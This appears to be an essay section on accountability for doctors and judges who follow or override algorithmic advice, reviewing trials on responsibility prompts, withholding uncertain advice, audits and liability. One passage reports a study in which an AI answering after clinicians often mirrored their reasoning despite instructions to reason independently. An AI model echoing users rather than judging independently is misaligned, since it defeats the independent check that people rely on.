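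Elish's argument gives no general reason to excuse following more than overriding. The operators at Three Mile Island overrode a safety system and the Uber driver failed to override a self-driving car, but poor design limited what they could do in both cases. If a hospital gives a doctor 30 seconds per patient and hides the test results behind the tool's recommendation, she has less control over both choices and deserves less blame for either. A doctor with time to examine her patient and the authority to decide does not have that excuse.

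### Justification, culpability and regret

Before the decision, a doctor does need a better reason to override a more accurate tool than she would need to follow it. The reason should be specific to the patient, such as his tender ribs, or to the tool, such as a known weakness with patients like him. But once she has strong evidence against the tool's advice, she needs a special justification for following it. The tool's accuracy may shorten her explanation for following it, but she still has to examine the patient to find out whether she has such evidence.

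A doctor who overrode an algorithm is no more to blame for a bad outcome than one who followed it, if both took equal care and had equally good grounds. Suppose two doctors work at the hospital with the 5% threshold. The first doctor's tool recommended discharge, and after examining her patient she put his risk at 3%. The second doctor's tool recommended admission, but she found enough reassuring evidence to put her patient's risk at 3% too. Both estimates were sound, so the doctors took the same reasonable risk in sending their patients home, and by bad luck both patients had heart attacks.

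In real cases, nobody can be sure that the second doctor's estimate was sound. Overriding an accurate tool is often a mistake, so a failed override is some evidence of poor judgment. People who rate such physicians as less reasonable may be drawing this inference. The evidence justifies a closer look at her decision, but if that shows she weighed the tool's advice properly, she doesn't deserve blame. The first doctor should face the same questions, since she may have followed good advice without examining her patient.

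Regret does not have to match culpability. Both doctors have reason to wish they had admitted their patients, and since the harm is the same, neither has reason to wish it more. The second may still feel worse because she can easily imagine having followed the advice, which is understandable but does not show that she did anything wrong. The first would have more to reproach herself for if she had followed the tool despite good evidence that it was wrong. A failed override should make a doctor slightly less confident in her own judgment, and a failure after following the tool should make her slightly less confident in the tool, though a single case is weak evidence about either.

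## Designs that equalize responsibility for following and overriding

If two doctors take equal care and their patients suffer equal harm, the one who overrode an algorithm should not face worse consequences than the one who followed it. A hospital can narrow the difference by penalizing doctors less for failed overrides, or by holding them more accountable for following bad advice.

In the earlier calculation, the doctor's penalty was 1 for a needless admission and 3 for a missed heart attack. An extra penalty of 2 for a failed override lowered her threshold for admission from 25% to 16.7%. If the hospital cut that extra penalty to 0.5, the threshold would rise to 22.2%, and she would discharge the man whose risk she puts at 20%. The hospital could also leave the extra penalty alone and raise the penalty for a needless admission on the tool's advice by two thirds. Both penalties would then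 be two thirds higher than they should be, and her threshold would return to 25%.

Penalizing errors made by following the algorithm is riskier than cutting the penalty for overriding it. Cutting that penalty at most lets the doctor follow her own judgment, so it reduces accuracy only if her judgment is poor, as it was for most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied. A penalty for following can lead her to act against her own judgment. If the hospital added 3, instead of two thirds, to the cost of a needless admission, she would discharge patients she thought had a 40% chance of a heart attack.

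### Prompts about responsibility

The easiest remedy to implement is an on-screen message that reminds the physician who is responsible. Liu and Wu (2026) compared several such messages in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, a trial with 96 physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases from the country's medical licensing exam. After giving a first diagnosis, they saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and rationale, and could revise their own if the two differed.

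Liu and Wu randomly assigned the physicians to four groups of 24. They told one group that the physician alone was responsible for the diagnosis, and another that the physician and the AI shared responsibility equally. In a third group, a prompt appeared whenever the physician and the AI disagreed, asking the physician to check the information and take responsibility for the final decision. The control group saw no statement about responsibility.

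| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Prompt at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The prompt raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), or about one more correct diagnosis per physician. Telling physicians they were fully responsible made no difference. Physicians who shared responsibility were less accurate, which could be chance (p = .07), but their confidence was clearly further from their accuracy. They were right only half the time, so a gap that wide almost certainly means they were overconfident.

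Prompted physicians agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group did, so the prompt did not make them more willing to override it. Physicians who shared responsibility also revised more often, at a rate not clearly different from the prompted group's, but ended up 22 points less accurate. The prompted physicians therefore seem to have been better at choosing when to revise.

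The prompted physicians may also have had more information. The trial's registered protocol, also titled *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, mentions showing the AI's confidence level to the prompted group but not to the other groups. Physicians who knew when the AI's confidence was low could have made better choices without feeling more responsible. The protocol summarizes the prompt but does not give its exact wording, so a hospital could not simply copy it.

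Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the doctors felt, so the trial cannot show that this feeling caused the improvement. Nobody could be harmed in the trial, and the session lasted about ten minutes, or roughly a minute per case, according to the registry entry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026). Liu and Wu also warn that doctors may stop noticing such prompts over time.

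A prompt that appears only at disagreement doesn't address mistakes that the doctor and the tool share. In the trial, physicians who agreed with the AI went straight to the next case. A hospital could show the same prompt at a random sample of agreements, which would remind doctors that following is also a decision. That would take them some time on cases where they are usually right, and nobody has shown that it would help.

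### Judging the case before seeing the advice

The order of work can affect how harshly other people judge an override. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* details the case used in the experiment that Penn State described. A 50-year-old comes to an emergency department with neurological symptoms and has a brain scan. The radiologist misses a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, so the patient receives a clot-dissolving drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

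Of the 282 participants, 142 read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of them (74.7%) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The other 140 read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with its result, and 74 of them (52.9%) thought the radiologist had failed in that duty.

In an earlier experiment by the same research team, which used the same story, 56.3% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI. A second reading may therefore remove most of the extra blame for overriding. This compares two separate experiments, but their results for a single reading were similar (72.9% and 74.7%), which makes the comparison more believable.

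It is unclear whether participants were impressed by the independent judgment or by the extra effort. The experiment did not include a radiologist who looked twice after seeing the AI's result, which would have taken the same effort without an independent first opinion. It also did not include a radiologist who followed an AI that missed the bleed, so it cannot show whether reading twice narrows the gap in blame between wrongly following the AI and wrongly overriding it. If reading twice reduces blame equally for both mistakes, the gap would remain.

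Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State why the asymmetry matters to patients: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Radiologists who fear this may order extra scans, and patients then bear the anxiety and the cost. Reading every scan twice is also expensive, so a hospital would have to weigh the radiologists' time against the needless scans that a second reading prevents.

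Recording a first opinion can also make it riskier to follow the algorithm. Suppose the chest-pain doctor writes that the man should stay in hospital, then discharges him on the tool's advice. If he has a heart attack, anyone who reads the chart will see that she abandoned a correct judgment. This risk would discourage her from giving up her own view too easily, but also from correcting it when the tool is right.

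Judging first may not make decisions more accurate. In a trial with 70 clinicians, diagnostic performance was similar whether they saw an AI's opinion before or after forming their own. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that clinicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. It also reports that an AI that answered second often mirrored the doctor's thinking, despite instructions to reason independently. A hospital that wants doctors to form an independent opinion first should therefore also keep that opinion from the AI.

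### Predictions without recommendations

If a recommendation makes one option the default, a hospital could show the doctor only the estimated risk. Albright's results suggest that this would affect decisions, since Kentucky's recommendations changed bail decisions by judges who already had the risk ratings. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, if the person deciding already has the algorithm's risk estimate and wants the same outcome as the institution, adding a recommendation can only make decisions worse.

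That condition did not hold in Kentucky, where the legislature wanted more releases than judges were granting. If judges released more people because they could point to the recommendation, removing it would remove their protection from blame. Each judge would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, so similar defendants might be treated differently. Predictions without recommendations are therefore better suited to a hospital whose doctors agree on how much risk is acceptable than to a court system whose judges disagree about it.

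McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest that a tool should less often give the recommendation people are most afraid to override. If doctors rarely dare to reject advice to admit a patient, the tool should recommend admission only at a somewhat higher risk. In their first example, with the same costs as before, the best threshold for the tool's signal rises only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51.

### Withholding advice when the algorithm is unsure

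An algorithm could also give no advice in borderline cases. Suppose the tool in McLaughlin and Spiess's first example recommends discharge when its signal is in the lowest third, recommends admission when it is in the highest third, and labels the rest uncertain. The doctor then bears no extra loss for a mistake about a patient in the middle third, because she has no recommendation to override. The table gives the expected loss per patient.

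| Extra cost of discharging an ill patient against advice | Tool always advises | Tool may be unsure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.191 | 0.127 |
| Without limit | 0.219 | 0.139 |

Letting the tool report uncertainty helps the doctor a great deal, mostly because three possible answers give her more information than two. Nearly all of the improvement would occur even if she had no fear of overriding the tool. But when the extra burden of overriding has no limit, about a fifth of the improvement comes from relieving it.

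Withholding advice is harder to justify when the doctor would otherwise see a full risk estimate, because she then loses information. In McLaughlin and Spiess's second example, the doctor's fear of overriding raised her expected loss from 0.333 to 0.375. If the tool withheld its estimate whenever it was between 37.5% and 62.5%, she would rely on her own signal for those patients, and her loss would fall to 0.344. This would reverse three quarters of the increase caused by her fear. Withholding the same estimates from a doctor without this fear would raise her loss from 0.333 to 0.339.

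These calculations assume that doctors treat silence as neutral. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided on treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI estimated the chance of each of three causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some clinicians, it withheld its wrong estimates and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers decisions for which the AI's estimate was wrong, plus a few for which the researchers withheld a correct estimate to make the system more realistic.

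| | No AI | Estimate shown | Estimate withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing the wrong estimates had increased both kinds of error. Withholding them removed almost all of the increase in needless treatments but none of the increase in missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing estimate for a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it, even after confirming that it did not mean this. The clinicians may also have thought more readily of the diseases for which the AI did give an estimate.

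If the chest-pain tool withheld its estimate for the man's heart, his doctor might make the same mistake and send him home. Withholding advice is therefore most dangerous where missing a disease is much worse than treating someone needlessly. Clinicians who had used decision tools before did about as well with the estimates withheld as with no AI, so training might help. However, they also differed from the other clinicians in age, sex and profession.

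The researchers also knew the correct diagnoses and used them to decide what advice to withhold. An algorithm in real use would have to estimate when its advice was wrong, so it would withhold more good advice and show more bad advice. Because nobody penalized the clinicians for overriding, the experiment tested a remedy for automation bias more than one for compliance bias.

Withholding advice on some decisions can also change how people respond to an algorithm's advice on others. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions with an AI's help. For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

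Among the 30% who rated their own financial skills most highly, 53.3% of decisions changed to match the advice if the AI had sometimes been silent, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among the rest, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Occasional silence may therefore lead confident people who override too much to follow advice more often, without making others rely on it less.

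Following the advice did not always improve a decision, because the AI told people who had already made a good choice to switch to an equally good one. Exploratory results suggest that the AI's silence also made confident participants more accurate. But on decisions where the AI was silent for one group, the other group could receive more of these pointless recommendations. Confident participants may have lost patience with them, which would mean that silence itself explains less of the difference in accuracy.

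An algorithm can also give advice where people need it most. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring experiment, participants decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. The participants knew each applicant's role, while the algorithm had data only on personality type. All the engineers were good hires, but only 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants were.

One version of the algorithm recommended whatever was best for each personality type across all roles. The researchers designed another version for the cases where participants would be uncertain, assuming that they would hire the engineers anyway, so it recommended against one personality type that the first version favored. Participants made better decisions with the second version, although someone who followed it blindly would have done worse than with the first. To design it, the researchers had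 to know where participants would be uncertain, and a hospital would have to learn this about its own doctors.

### Reasons for both decisions

When only an override requires a written reason, as in Kentucky, following the algorithm takes less work. If the doctor has to write a reason of similar length whichever way she decides, the effort no longer affects her choice. She might write "tender ribs, normal troponin" for a discharge or "ribs not tender, risk factors present" for an admission. Equal paperwork does not reduce the regret or blame she expects after a failed override, but it lets a reviewer read her reason in both cases.

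Requiring doctors to give reasons for following an algorithm's advice, as well as for overriding it, could also reduce automation bias, because a doctor who has to record what she found on examination is more likely to examine the patient. But doctors already type nonsense into override boxes that nobody reads, and they would have many more reasons to write because they would follow advice far more often than they override it. A hospital might therefore require reasons only for serious decisions, or for a random sample of them.

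### Auditing followed advice

Reviewing only the overrides can miss most of the errors. In an earlier example, an algorithm was right in 90% of 1,000 cases, and a reluctant overseer overrode it 29 times. Nine of those overrides were mistakes, but so were 80 of the 971 decisions in which she followed the algorithm. A hospital that reviewed only the overrides would find the nine mistaken ones but miss the other 80 errors. If it also reviewed 100 of the followed decisions at random, it would find about eight more errors and could estimate how many it was missing.

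Doctors also need to hear about these errors. In the earlier calculation about regret, a doctor who learned only about missed heart attacks lowered her threshold for admission from 5% to 2.6%. In that model, regularly hearing about patients admitted unnecessarily would bring it back to 5%. The hospital would have to collect results for admitted patients and phone a sample of discharged patients, including those the tool had recommended discharging.

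An audit can also discourage good decisions if it measures how often people follow advice instead of how well they decide. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers to sort images with an AI's help. A human resources specialist would rate them, and 30% would be offered further work at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's accuracy, but for some workers also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's recommendation.

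Workers whose reliance was visible changed their answers to match the AI in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when it was private. Their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. They spent slightly longer on their first answers but did not become better at choosing when to accept the AI's advice. Their accuracy was lower even though they knew the specialist had been told to rate them on how accurate they would be at the same task.

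Almog also tried telling workers that the specialist knew about their good record on the platform, but this did not help. Their worry about being judged for using the AI's advice was reasonable. When Almog rehired some of them to rate one another, they penalized three extra uses of the advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though they stood to earn more by choosing an accurate partner.

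These results show what can happen when a design discourages people from following an AI that is usually right. They may apply less to a doctor who fears a lawsuit over an override, since the workers risked nothing comparable. The specialist also saw how many answers had changed but not why. A hospital that audits followed advice should therefore ask whether the doctor had grounds for each decision, and avoid publishing a ranking of doctors by how often they follow the AI.

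### Judging the process

Psychologists such as Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock distinguish accountability for an outcome from accountability for the process that led to it. Under process accountability, a reviewer asks whether the chest-pain doctor examined her patient, gave the tool's advice proper weight and had a sufficient reason for her decision. The reviewer would judge her the same way whether or not the patient had a heart attack.

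Knowing the outcome can influence a reviewer. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people who evaluate judges are supposed to assess the reasoning in their written opinions and disregard how the case turned out. But the evaluators know more about the outcome than the judge did, which may affect their view of the reasoning. A hospital could reduce this problem by giving reviewers the chart only up to the moment of decision and mixing cases where the patient was harmed with cases where the patient wasn't. Reviewers would still need to see the tool's recommendation, because it was part of the evidence.

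Process accountability should penalize careful overrides less and careless following more, so it is the most direct way to treat equal care equally. But people can write good reasons for bad decisions. Many of the bail judges who did worse than the algorithm could probably have given plausible reasons for each override. To detect this problem, a hospital would also have to compare the results of many overrides with what the tool's advice would have produced. It could use those totals to retrain doctors or adjust the tool without punishing anyone for a single bad outcome.

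### Legal protection and hospital liability

Maine's safe harbor protected doctors who followed a guideline. A legislature could also protect a doctor who overrides an algorithm, if she examined the patient and recorded a specific reason before anyone knew the outcome. The reason would have to concern something the tool did not take into account, such as pain when she pressed the man's ribs, or a known weakness in the tool. A general distrust of computers would not qualify.

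Such a law would reduce accuracy if doctors used it to protect poorly founded overrides, and it could leave some injured patients without compensation. It might also have little effect, as in Maine, if doctors doubted that it would protect them in court. The mock-juror experiment suggests that hospitals could gain some of the same protection without a new law by documenting a doctor's independent examination.

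Another design would make the hospital pay for the injury whether the doctor followed the tool or overrode it. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) describes how AI shortens each consultation on online medical platforms, which benefits the platform, while individual physicians bear much of the legal and reputational risk of a wrong diagnosis. A hospital that paid for both kinds of error would have more reason to buy a reliable tool and give doctors time to check it.

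A liable hospital might also pressure doctors to follow the tool if its lawyers thought overrides were harder to defend. Some malpractice insurers have already made compliance with their guidelines a condition of coverage. Hospital liability would therefore work best alongside a rule that bars supervisors from disciplining a doctor for a careful override.

Removing personal liability would not by itself make doctors use algorithms well. Danish physicians face almost no malpractice lawsuits, yet they still gave an AI's results too little weight. Where doctors already override too much, further protection could make their decisions worse. The hospital can also compensate the family without telling the doctor that she is only half responsible. Telling her that would be unwise, given how overconfident Liu and Wu's physicians became when they supposedly shared responsibility with the AI. The hospital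 can still ask her what she found when she examined the man, whether she followed the algorithm or overrode it.
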